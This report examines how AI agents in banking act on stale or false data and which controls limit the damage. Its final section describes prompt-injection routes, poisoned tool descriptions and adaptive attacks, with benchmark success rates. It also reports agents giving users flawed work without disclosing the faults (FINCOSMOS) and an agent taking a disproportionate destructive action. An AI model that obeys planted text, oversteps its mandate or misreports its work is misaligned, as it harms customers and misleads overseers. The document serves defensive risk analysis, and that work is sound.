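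In one stale-data scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current. Retrying failed calls fixed the timeouts, but no repair helped with stale data, because a repeated request returns the same old figure. The agent has to recognize from the date that the figure is unusable.

The last row describes the borrower whose repayment went to a holding account. A search of the loan record finds no March repayment, and an agent passes only if it treats this as missing information rather than proof that the customer didn't pay. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-fault scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. With only ten scenarios per fault, small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between the first four faults and the last four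 is large.

### Does a later correct result repair the damage?

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested whether an agent does worse with bad data than with no data. They gave agents questions that required several searches and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how many words matched the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with genuine search results, 52.7 with no results and 2.8 when every search returned text from the wrong page. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7 under the same three conditions.

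One early error did much less harm than sources that stayed wrong, which caused the severe damage. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, close to its normal level, when it received misleading text at first but could get genuine results later.

This suggests that a bank's agent could correct many mistakes if it consulted a second, independent source. Consulting three systems that all copy one faulty feed would be closer to the case in which every search is wrong. However, the models are old and mostly small, and the damage with GPT-4o shows only that the effect isn't limited to the smallest ones.

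### When cleaning the data is part of the job

In the tests so far, nobody asked the agents to look for faults. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen model configurations on 57 data-analysis tasks. The data had problems such as missing values and inconsistent columns, and the agents had to prepare it before analysing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best, at just over 39% correct, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12%.

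Most of the failures arose while the agents were exploring, checking and repairing the data, before they began the analysis. In one example, an agent read a file describing how the data's owner had dealt with missing values. It then deleted every row that lacked a figure for the number of doctors, and a table it needed later came out empty. An agent that cleaned a loan book this way might discard the accounts that need attention.

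Xi and colleagues also found that GPT-5 scored 61.7% on tasks when it received the information directly, but 49.6% on the same tasks when it had to find the information in files that contained irrelevant material. Tests that supply clean, ready-made inputs therefore leave out part of the difficulty. The models they tested all date from 2025, and newer ones would very likely score higher.

### What reduced the problem

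The simplest remedy is to give the agent an extra instruction. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six of their models. One told the agent to compare each result with what it already knew, another to run an additional, different check if the two conflicted, and a third to tell the user about any conflict. The table gives the mean adoption rates.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
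|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption of false results most for searches and sub-agents, but it also made the agents less accurate when the results were correct. Accuracy on genuine search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, almost entirely because Qwen3-30B dropped by 19 points. The instruction to verify left accuracy almost unchanged, so Yang and colleagues consider it the best starting point. Its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false calculations fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Gemma-4-31B's barely changed.

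Even the best instruction left most of the problem in place. Zhang and colleagues also saw only modest gains from sceptical prompts. They explain that an agent that rejects bad evidence falls back on what the model already knows, which helps only if that knowledge is reliable. A collections agent that rejects a loan record has no other knowledge of the balance, so it has to look elsewhere or stop.

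Labeling false search results as unreliable only slightly reduced how often agents adopted them. When the researchers gave the results a "Low" reliability label and told the agents to consider it, mean adoption was 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for a "High" label and 75.4% for no label. Naming the source, such as Reuters or Reddit, made little difference. When the agents weren't told to consider the labels, none had a statistically clear effect on mean adoption. A bank that adds a quality flag to its records should not assume that an agent will act on it. The flag also has to be accurate to be useful, as Chen and colleagues found with marked records.

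Further training gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained three models on pairs of responses to the same false result, teaching them to prefer the response that resisted it. All three then adopted false results less often, but the rate fell by less than five points. Rewarding correct answers lowered the rate in one model and raised it slightly in the other two. A fourth model, trained to imitate a teacher model, became much less accurate with genuine results and no better at resisting false ones. The training sets contained only hundreds of examples, so a large developer might get better results.

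The researchers also tried changing the models' internal activity directly. A mild adjustment cut one model's adoption of false calculations from 58% to 45% without reducing its accuracy on correct ones. The strongest adjustment reduced that accuracy from 100% to 10%.

Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. When checked against the true results for GPT-4o-mini, the monitor performed no better than withholding answers at random. The second rule would miss a false balance in a bank record, because a tool would have returned that number.

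### Tests with financial material

Few experiments that use financial data plant faults in the records to test how an agent handles them. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gives agents realistic assistant tasks, but its client data is synthetic and carefully standardised, so an agent could do well without encountering a contradictory record.

The closest tests of whether agents act on false information involve trading. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang, 2026), three language models sold all their holdings after being given a fake headline. They did the same when given hoaxes that had actually circulated, including the false press release that crashed the share price of the technology company Emulex in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents acting on these decisions, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. The simulation supports the earlier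 point about shared sources, although a news story is a very different input from a loan record.

*TradeTrap* (2025) also used fabricated news but left market prices unchanged, so the agents could have weighed the news against accurate data. An agent that was free to adapt its strategy made large, erratic changes to its holdings. Another, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, stayed much closer to its normal trading. Fixed steps may therefore limit the effect of a false input on an agent, but they don't help when a rule depends on the false value, such as a wrong count of days overdue in "send a demand after five days overdue".

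Other tests are closer to accounting:

- *FinVerBench* (2026) changes a single line in a company's financial statements and measures whether a model detects the error. The models know that they are looking for mistakes, which a collections agent normally doesn't.
- *FinBalance* (2026) gives models synthetic business documents, some of them contradictory, and has them write the ledger entries. The test software then applies those entries and checks whether the resulting balance sheet is correct. This is probably the nearest equivalent to a bank agent that posts transactions.

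Studies suggest that financial agents fail more because of how they handle data than because of their high-level reasoning. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes how small errors in extracting figures, matching them across sources and calculating with them carry through to the result. *FinVerify* (2026) examined 190 failed runs by finance agents and attributed 16.8% to a wrong definition, method or interpretation, but only 1.6% to figures from the wrong period. The 1.6% does not show that agents handle stale data well, because it depends on how often the tasks involved stale data.

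An agent's finished work can also hide the failure. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), agents including Claude, Codex, Gemini and Kimi tested trading strategies for users. Thirty-five users received work that looked complete but had faults the agent's report didn't mention, such as using data from after the permitted date or testing a different strategy from the one requested.

### How far the results apply to banks

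The override rates are the least useful figures for a bank, because a model's training data may include the name of the German chancellor but won't show whether a customer paid £240 on 27 February. With no other evidence, accepting the loan record is the sensible choice, and in the worked example it would be right for 99.5% of accounts. An agent that wrongly rejected just 1% of the correct balances would hold up 1,990 accounts to catch at most 1,000 faulty ones. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a test of mathematical agents, therefore also measures how often an agent distrusts a valid result.

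The more relevant test is whether an agent reacts to a visible sign of trouble, such as an old date, a disagreement between two systems or an unexpectedly empty result. The agents in Mazumder and Lia's scenarios reacted to such signs only about half the time. This is weak evidence about any particular bank, but it gives reason to doubt that an agent will make up for poor data without help.

Some experiments also make the fault easier to find than it would be in a bank. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), for example, a tool reports an amount for the wrong shop while the original table stays correct, so an agent can find the mistake by checking the table. In a bank, the stored record itself may be wrong, so checking it again would not reveal the error.

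A bank's agents might notice more errors than these tests suggest. Stronger models have come out since, and the larger models in Yang and colleagues' study generally resisted false results better than the small ones. Bank records also have dates, fixed formats and totals that should match, which give an agent more to check than a web page does. The experiments mostly score answers, so it is unclear whether an agent would check more carefully before moving money.

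Finally, the share of faults that get through in a single incident may be far from the average adoption rate. If the collections agent accepted 68% of the 1,000 wrong balances, it would send 680 wrong demands instead of 1,000, and the amplification factor would fall from 33 to about 23. But if all 1,000 errors have the same cause, one model will probably treat most of them alike and catch nearly all or nearly none. In *When Tools Lie*, three runs under the same conditions gave the same outcome in 57 of 60 cases. Loan accounts differ more than repeated runs of one problem do, so the bank's result might be less uniform, but it could still be far from 68%.

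## Which controls catch bad data before an agent acts on it?

Agents often accept plausible false values, and telling them to verify results only partly helps, so a bank needs checks outside the agent. The table lists seven in the order they apply to the data, with examples from collections.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sources | An address taken from an old letter | An error in the approved database | The agent has to stop when the approved source is blank |
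| Recorded origin and lineage | Balances from a feed the bank knows to be faulty | Faults that nobody has discovered yet | Mapping old systems and keeping the map current |
| Freshness limits | Last week's balance | An up-to-date record of a false fact | More queries to the ledger |
| Agreed definitions | "Days overdue" counted in two ways | A wrong figure under the right definition | Getting departments to agree |
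| Second source | A repayment that one database lacks and another has | A fault that both sources share | False alarms for staff to check |
| Limits on the action | A demand for £240,000 instead of £240 | A wrong demand of normal size | Delays to unusual but correct actions |
| Quarantine of the agent's notes | A guess that would later look like evidence | True facts joined by a false conclusion | Useful notes lost or delayed |

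### Approved sources and lineage

A bank can list the databases an agent may read for each kind of fact and have the surrounding software block every other query. For example, if a collections agent may take addresses only from the customer file and the file has none, the agent has to stop or ask a person.

Lineage, the recorded path that data took, helps once someone finds a fault. If staff learn that an overnight feed dropped some repayments, they can use lineage to see which balances came through that feed, and the bank can block any action that relies on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes lineage from provenance, the record of where data came from and under what rights. Origin matters because a balance from the ledger deserves more trust than one that a language model read off a scanned letter. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) recommends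 marking facts that a model extracted in this way.

Zhang also wants databases to record the conditions under which a result holds, because an agent can't reconstruct them afterwards. In one example, an agent preparing a fraud report asks how many accounts were linked to a particular account. The database finds 343 but returns only the first 100, and an agent that doesn't know the total may report 100. Even an agent that receives the total could ignore it, so Zhang wants software to enforce these conditions, in this case by rejecting the answer "100" before anyone sees it.

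Conclusions drawn from missing records are harder to trace. When the agent decides that the borrower missed the March instalment, it relies on a search that found nothing. If staff later match the stray £240 to the loan, a check of the records the agent used will show no changes, because the repayment wasn't among them. Zhang's solution is to record a generous list of inputs for each conclusion and treat the conclusion as possibly stale when any of them changes, which leads to some needless rechecking. Lineage is also expensive to set up and maintain, according to the Basel Committee.

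### Freshness limits

A freshness limit sets the maximum age of a record that an agent may act on. The limit should depend on how quickly the fact changes, so an hour might suit a balance and a month might suit an address.

In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) simulated a company whose software licences, users and prices kept changing, and asked an agent 180 questions about it. The agent read stored copies that the system refreshed every one, seven or thirty days, depending on the type of record. After 28 days, four of its answers were wrong only because the data had gone out of date. When they turned the refreshes off, the number rose to 45. They tested a single system, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

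Ordinary software can enforce such rules faster than a language model can. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), retrieval took about 2.1 seconds with a fixed rule that dropped superseded facts, compared with 16 to 18 seconds for methods that used a model to rank or verify them. But the rule needs the right date. If the bank refreshed a copy this morning from a feed that stalled yesterday, the copy looks new but its data is a day old.

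Even a current record can become wrong between the agent's decision and the action. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, express this as a formula for a fact that changes at a constant rate λ:

```
chance that the fact still holds = e^(−λ × age of record) × e^(−λ × delay before action)
```

Suppose about 5% of overdue customers pay each day, the agent's record is half a day old when it decides to send a demand letter, and the letter leaves two days later. The chance that the customer still owes the money when the letter leaves is 0.975 × 0.905, or 88%, so about 12% of the letters are already out of date. An up-to-date record would only reduce this to just under 10%.

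A bank can fix this by reading the balance again just before it sends the letter. Merimi and colleagues tested five models on invented decisions, such as restaurant choices, and then gave them news that came out after the decision. When the news made the original choice wrong, the models changed it in 91% to 100% of cases. Some also overreacted, and two abandoned every sound choice when the news concerned a disruption that would end before the planned activity. A bank can avoid such overreactions to loan balances by having ordinary software compare the earlier and later figures.

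### Agreed definitions

The Cognitive World opinion article *Agentic AI Fails in the Layer SR 26-2 Left to You* describes a hypothetical agent that has to transfer "available" funds. The treasury counts money as available if nobody has a claim on it, while the risk department counts it only within a daily limit. In the ledger, money is available only after settlement, and the reporting team applies its own test. The agent might combine these four definitions into one that nobody approved. No alarm would sound, because each system would be working as designed.

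Written definitions help models interpret data correctly. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, tested four models on questions about a payments database. In the database's fee table, an empty field means that a fee applies to every case, but a reader might take it to mean "unknown". Access to written definitions raised accuracy on the hard questions from 13.9–37.0%, depending on the model, to 55.1–77.4%.

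How agents received the definitions also mattered. Agents that could look up one rule at a time applied the full fee rule in 39% to 98% of the cases that needed it, compared with 3% to 9% when the same material was in a long prompt. On hard questions outside the subject of the definitions, looking them up had no detectable advantage over the prompt, so a bank would have to write definitions for each area in which it uses agents.

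An accuracy of 77.4% is still too low for an agent that moves money. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) describes using software to build the definition into the query instead of relying on the model to apply it. When Ye turned the definitions into ready-made queries, they correctly answered all 176 questions they covered. But someone has to write and maintain a query for every measure, and the queries don't help with unexpected questions.

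A bank can also let the model write the query but have software reject it if it breaks a rule. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, tested this on simulated car-dealer records and real vehicle-safety data. In 35% to 47% of questions, models that had exact definitions but no enforced access policy still broke the limits on which data a user could see. With enforcement, none of the four models broke them. Compared with direct querying, the system took 1.3 times as long and used about five times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Enforcement didn't solve problems of judgement, such as recognising that a user had asked for an undefined measure.

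### Comparing with a second source

The false loan record would pass every control described so far. It comes from the approved database, is up to date and uses the agreed definition. To find the missing £240, the bank has to compare the loan record with another source, such as its record of incoming payments.

The comparison works only if the two sources fail independently. Suppose two databases each hold a wrong balance for 0.5% of the 200,000 accounts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for only about 200,000 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 5 accounts, and the comparison exposes nearly all the other errors. But if both copied their balances from one faulty feed, they contain the same 1,000 wrong balances, and the comparison finds none of them. Lineage records can show the bank whether the databases share a feed.

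A second language model used as a checker isn't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions, two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so a more accurate checker may not be more independent.

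### How many accounts should staff check?

Comparisons also raise false alarms, such as when a payment has reached one database but not yet the other. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong records and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. It stops 900 of the 1,000 wrong balances and also flags 1,990 of the 199,000 correct accounts. Staff then have 2,890 accounts to review, which takes about a day and a half at 2,000 a day. The agent still sends 100 wrong demands, and the amplification factor over three days falls from 33 to about 3.

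Many checks produce a score, and the bank chooses the score at which to hold an account. If a review costs £5, the bank should hold an account when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm of one wrong action, is more than £5. For a wrong demand that costs £45, as in the earlier example, the bank should hold accounts with more than an 11% chance of error. For a £2,000 payment that it can't recover, the threshold is 0.25%.

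The next table compares the 90%/1% check with two invented settings. The lenient one catches 60% of errors and flags 0.1% of correct accounts, while the strict one catches 98% of errors and flags 5% of correct accounts.

| Setting | Errors caught | Correct accounts flagged | Accounts sent to staff | Cost of reviews | Cost per additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 600 | 199 | 799 | £3,995 | £7 |
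| Middle (90%/1%) | 900 | 1,990 | 2,890 | £14,450 | £35 |
| Strict | 980 | 9,950 | 10,930 | £54,650 | £503 |

Moving from the middle to the strict setting sends staff another 8,040 accounts to check and catches 80 more errors, at about £503 per extra error caught. That is worth paying to prevent an unrecoverable £2,000 payment, but not to prevent a £45 letter. If a wrong action costs only £15, the lenient setting is best.

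The calculation assumes that staff correct every error they receive, which they can't do if they have only the same loan record. It also assumes a stable catch rate, although a check may catch or miss all the errors that share a cause.

False alarms may also lead staff to dismiss alerts without checking them. At the middle setting, more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts are correct.

### Limits on the action: Citigroup's mistaken order

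A plausibility limit applies to the proposed action, regardless of the data behind it, so it can stop the effects of faults that nobody foresaw. A limit on each action won't stop a wrong payment demand for £240, because a correct one looks the same, but a limit on the total number of demands might. If the bank normally sends 400 demands a day, a list of 1,400 is a reason to stop the run.

Citigroup had no limit on an order's total value on 2 May 2022, when a trader in London tried to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. No AI agent was involved. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

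The trader checked the value on the screen. The system normally calculated it by multiplying the number of units by the price of a share index, but the price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, close enough to the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them. A warning about the size of the whole basket gave no amount because it also lacked market data. Both checks failed because they depended on the same kind of missing data.

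A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. A few were *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override. The rest were *soft blocks*, and the trader dismissed all of them at once without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A final box showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

After further blocks, $189 billion of the order reached an algorithm designed to sell the shares in portions over the day. Other controls suspended most of the orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled, about 14 minutes after placing the order. An index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

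A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have cancelled the order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk didn't get one, set at $4 billion, until 11 days after the error. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms, fined it £33,880,000 for wider failings between 2018 and 2022. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling.

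The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) suggests why the warnings had so little effect. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader told the firm that such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, internal auditors also found that managers in some trading businesses didn't monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks.

A hard block works whether or not the agent understands the problem, while a warning leaves the decision with whoever made the mistake. To an agent, a warning is just more text, and in the earlier experiments, labelling data as unreliable barely changed how agents used it.

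Hard blocks still need sensible limits. Citigroup's limit for a single stock was $2 billion, which the FCA considered too high. The blocks also removed 58 impossible orders one by one and let the rest of the basket continue, although so many impossible orders were good evidence that the whole basket was wrong. If several actions in an agent's run hit a limit, the bank should stop the whole run.

The bank also has to test that its blocks still work. In January 2021, Citigroup asked its technology team to switch off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug disabled several more. That May, the system generated more than a million orders for one client's trade in a single stock, at about 600 a second. The staff monitoring the algorithm got no alert because the bug had disabled the control that would have sent one.

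### The agent's own notes

Bad data can also come from the agent itself. A bank can quarantine the agent's notes so that later runs and other agents can't use them until they pass a check. Chen and colleagues' simulation showed that early checks matter most. Zhang recommends that every note carry a source and that the bank keep earlier versions so that it can undo a bad note.

Language models are poor at judging which notes to keep. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, had three models decide which AI-written notes about long conversations to keep. Of the 391 notes with a settled label, 78 lacked support in the conversation, and the models kept 59% to 89% of these, depending on the model and method. A typical unsupported note is that someone moved to Boston because of a new job, when the conversation mentions the move and the job but doesn't connect them.

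Stricter checking can introduce new errors. When Liu and Zhao asked the models to verify additional details, all of them true, the models sometimes rejected more of the valid notes. Checking only the sources that a note cites also causes mistakes, because about 60% of the notes whose cited sources weren't enough had support elsewhere in the conversation.

Waiting to check a note until the agent reads it is also risky. *STALE* (2026) reports that an agent may recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to use the new information, and that checking memories when they are saved can substantially improve results.

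A bank could avoid much of this by restricting what a note can contain. "No March repayment on the loan record at 14:00 on 8 March" remains true after the £240 turns up, but "customer missed March instalment" does not. Ordinary software can also check the first note against the loan database's history.

### Should a bank repair its data first?

Some argue that a bank should fix its data before it deploys agents. BizTech Magazine's *Data Governance Is the Foundation of Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents will amplify weak data "at machine speed" and urges companies to modernise their data foundations. The magazine belongs to a technology vendor, which has an interest in such projects, but there are good reasons to fix the data first. Every control above misses some faults, while a corrected record helps every agent and clerk who reads it. The controls also need good data, because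 a second source can expose a false balance only if it has the right one.

The opposing view is that compensating controls, which limit the harm from a known weakness without removing it, are enough for many uses. Cognitive World argues that banks already have many of the definitions they need and should enforce them when an agent acts. The Basel Committee is more cautious, saying of risk data that compensating controls work best when a bank takes more care with data that has known shortcomings. The largest banks have moved slowly towards the Committee's data principles, so a bank that waits for clean data could wait many years while its clerks keep working from the same faulty records.

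None of these sources compares the two approaches. In the worked example, having staff review all 200,000 accounts at £5 each would cost £1 million. With the middle setting, reviews and the remaining wrong demands together cost about £19,000, compared with £45,000 with no check. The controls are clearly the better choice for a collections agent that only sends letters, and the case for them is even stronger for an agent that sorts incoming mail.

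For payments, where each error puts £2,000 at stake, the strict setting leaves 20 errors and the total cost is about £95,000. But if the check shares a source with the faulty records and misses all 1,000 errors, the bank loses £2 million. The case for repairing data first is therefore strongest when the bank can't undo a wrong action and has no independent source to check it against.

Even then, the bank can limit repairs to the facts the agent depends on. For a collections agent, these are mainly the balance, the due date, the address and any unmatched payments. Staff can decide where to start by tracing the 900 errors that the check catches back to the feeds or procedures that caused them.

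## How does an agent become compromised, and how far can the damage spread?

An attacker can compromise an agent by planting text or false records where the agent will read them, stealing its credentials or tampering with one of its tools. An agent can also exceed its mandate without outside interference. The damage depends mainly on what the agent is allowed to do, how soon someone notices and whether the bank can reverse its actions.

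### Routes of compromise

A language model receives the bank's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. An attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, which means placing text in an email, invoice or web page so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker needs no password, since anyone can write to a bank. If the attack works, the agent follows the instruction using its own valid credentials.

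An attacker can also plant a false fact in a message, such as a new account number for one of the bank's suppliers. An agent that pays the supplier's next invoice into that account has followed its instructions. If the agent has saved the number in its memory, it may keep using it after the bank deletes the message.

A thief with an agent's credentials can make requests as that agent without having to deceive it. If several agents share one login, the bank's records may not show which of them made a request, so the thief's requests are harder to pick out.

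A supplier's update can turn a safe tool into a harmful one. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites an email tool called postmark-mcp that had 15 clean releases before one included code that stole emails. In another case, users downloaded sabotaged versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects software to language models, about 47,000 times in three hours. A bank that inspected such software only before first installing it would miss the change.

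Even a tool's description can carry an attack, because the model reads it when deciding which tool to use. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by putting the same hostile text in either a tool's output or its description. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of runs when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description. On the banking tasks, moving the text reversed the ranking of 55% of model pairs, so a bank that tests only with hostile tool outputs may choose the wrong model. For most models, though, testing only the output understated the risk by little or nothing.

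An agent can also exceed its mandate while staying within its permissions. Kodathala analyses 11 case studies from the two-week Agents of Chaos experiment, in which 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email, files and memory. Seven were failures of identity or authorisation, such as obeying a stranger. In one of the others, an agent took a disproportionate, destructive action on behalf of its own owner. Kodathala's access check would have allowed this action because the owner had the right to order it.

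### Poisoned records and honest mistakes

A supplier's file may show the wrong account number because a clerk mistyped it or because a fraudster sent the bank a convincing notice that the account had changed. Either way, the agent reads the number and pays the wrong account. Several controls against bad data therefore also help against attackers. These include using approved sources, checking data against a second source, limiting the agent's actions and quarantining its notes.

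These controls may become more important as models get better at ignoring planted instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injection attacks on models that write compliance documents. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attempts to override instructions never succeeded, attempts to extract data succeeded in 2% of trials, and attempts to falsify the content succeeded in 45%. A false claim doesn't have to look like an instruction, so a model that has learned to distrust planted instructions may still accept it.

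The main difference is that an attacker adapts to the check. The check in the earlier example caught 90% of wrong records, and nothing steers an honest mistake toward the 10% it missed. An attacker can keep trying until something gets through. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The attacker can also keep a payment just below the bank's limit, or falsify both sources.

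Tests on Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model since replaced by newer ones, show that repeating an attack can make it more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, ten would have been enough to pass 80% without safeguards, so some attacks probably kept failing however often the testers repeated them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

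### How often attacks succeed in simulated banks

Much of the research uses AgentDojo, a test that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent ordinary office tasks and hides hostile text in the material the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking part as having 16 tasks, such as paying a bill or changing an address, and nine attacker goals, such as redirecting a payment. Pairing each task with each goal gives 144 cases.

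AgentDojo's original attack text never succeeded when Kodathala tried it on two current models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 20 banking cases each. With so few cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. The text did affect the agents, though. When Kodathala added an outside check on their actions, the check blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

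An attack can also stop an agent from doing its job. Fable 5 completed all its tasks without hostile text and none with it. This result may exaggerate the problem. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that AgentDojo's hostile text sometimes replaces the bill the agent has to pay, which makes the task impossible.

Inaction can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. For their main tests, the researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification. A bank that wants an agent to work unsupervised might well give it the same instruction.

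#### Attacks that adapt

Ma and colleagues wrote software that rewrites the hostile text over six rounds, guided only by whether earlier versions succeeded. They tested it against ten defences, including PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads a document. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, PIGuard stopped every attack that used the original text, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded across banking, messaging and travel tasks.

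DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much stronger model, did better, but rewritten attacks still succeeded in 13.2% of the banking cases with the same filter in place. The filter also removed harmless text that the agent needed, so the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had no defence, rewritten attacks succeeded in 13.9% of banking cases in which the user specified the whole action. That rose to 23.2% when the agent had to find a detail such as the amount or recipient in a document, and to 66.7% when the document determined the action. The last figure comes from a single task with nine attacker goals, but the same pattern appeared in most of the other settings.

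Defences that track where each value came from worked better. One of them, ROPE, blocks a sensitive action if a value such as the recipient's account number comes from an untrusted document instead of the user. It reduced completion of ordinary AgentDojo tasks by at most seven percentage points. Such a rule can also stop an honest error in a document from reaching a payment. But 11 of the 16 banking tasks require the agent to take details from a document, so a bank would have to decide which documents to trust.

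#### Tests built for finance

In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) created 31 simulated financial workplaces with working databases and judged attacks by their effects on the records. They planted 107 weaknesses, based on real regulatory violations, and tried eight attack techniques on each. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Success rate, all attacks | Success rate, payments and settlement | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited |
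|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 17.9% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 26.2% |

The last column is closer to what a bank faces, because an attacker needs only one technique to work. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score better.

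In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The attacks came from people competing for prize money by trying to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into paying someone its rules didn't allow. Where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, the agents paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs (about 0.2%), and five of the models never did.

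Only a few attackers succeeded, and one person's session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments. Most of the 140 involved a forged record stating that the recipient had already passed verification, a tactic that worked on seven models. This is another case in which a false fact worked and plain persuasion usually failed.

When software checked each recipient against the approved list before releasing the payment, the agent paid no forbidden recipients in 69,297 runs. Uchibeke's company developed the check. The attackers wrote to the agent directly, so the result doesn't cover attacks hidden in documents. In 25,370 of the runs, the agent paid an approved recipient while under attack. Uchibeke didn't determine whether those payments were justified, and the check can't detect an unjustified payment to an approved recipient.

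In developers' own tests, few attacks succeed against the newest models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 web-browsing scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Neither test concerned banking.

The rates can't be compared directly, because the attacks, the agents' powers and the definitions of success differ. They do show that choosing a better model lowers the risk considerably. But a bank can't assume the risk is zero, so it also has to consider what a successful attack could do.

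### What determines the reach of the damage

A bank might have two agents that handle its suppliers. One can only read supplier files, while the other can also change a supplier's account number and release a payment.

| | Read-only agent | Agent that can change a payee and release a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Leaked supplier records | Leaked records and stolen money |
| Limit on the harm | The records it can reach, and whether it can send them out | The money it can reach, and any cap on payments |
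| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a copied record | The bank can stop a queued payment, but may never recover a final one |
| What remains after the bank cuts it off | Copies outside the bank, and false summaries in its files | The same, plus false account numbers that other systems may still pay |

Read-only access greatly reduces the direct danger, but a false summary can still lead a clerk or another agent to make the payment. The second agent is especially dangerous because it can both change the account number in the file and release the money. If it could do only one of these, a thief would have to find another way to do the other. The next section covers how a bank can separate such powers.

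As with honest errors, losses grow until the bank detects the problem, but an attacker can steal slowly to avoid notice. Suppose the payment agent pays 400 invoices over an eight-hour day, averaging £2,000 each. A thief who redirects all of them takes £100,000 an hour, so the bank loses £400,000 if it notices after four hours. Redirecting one invoice in 50 takes only £16,000 a day, but if the bank finds out when suppliers complain 30 working days later, it loses £480,000. A cap on daily payments wouldn't catch the slower theft, because the total amount paid out stays the same.

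The damage can also spread through other agents and tools. A customer service agent that can't make payments might write a false account number into a file that the payment agent reads later. To judge how far the damage could spread, a bank therefore has to look at the service agent's permissions and at every system that acts on its output. Any tool or sub-agent that receives an agent's credentials gains the same access.

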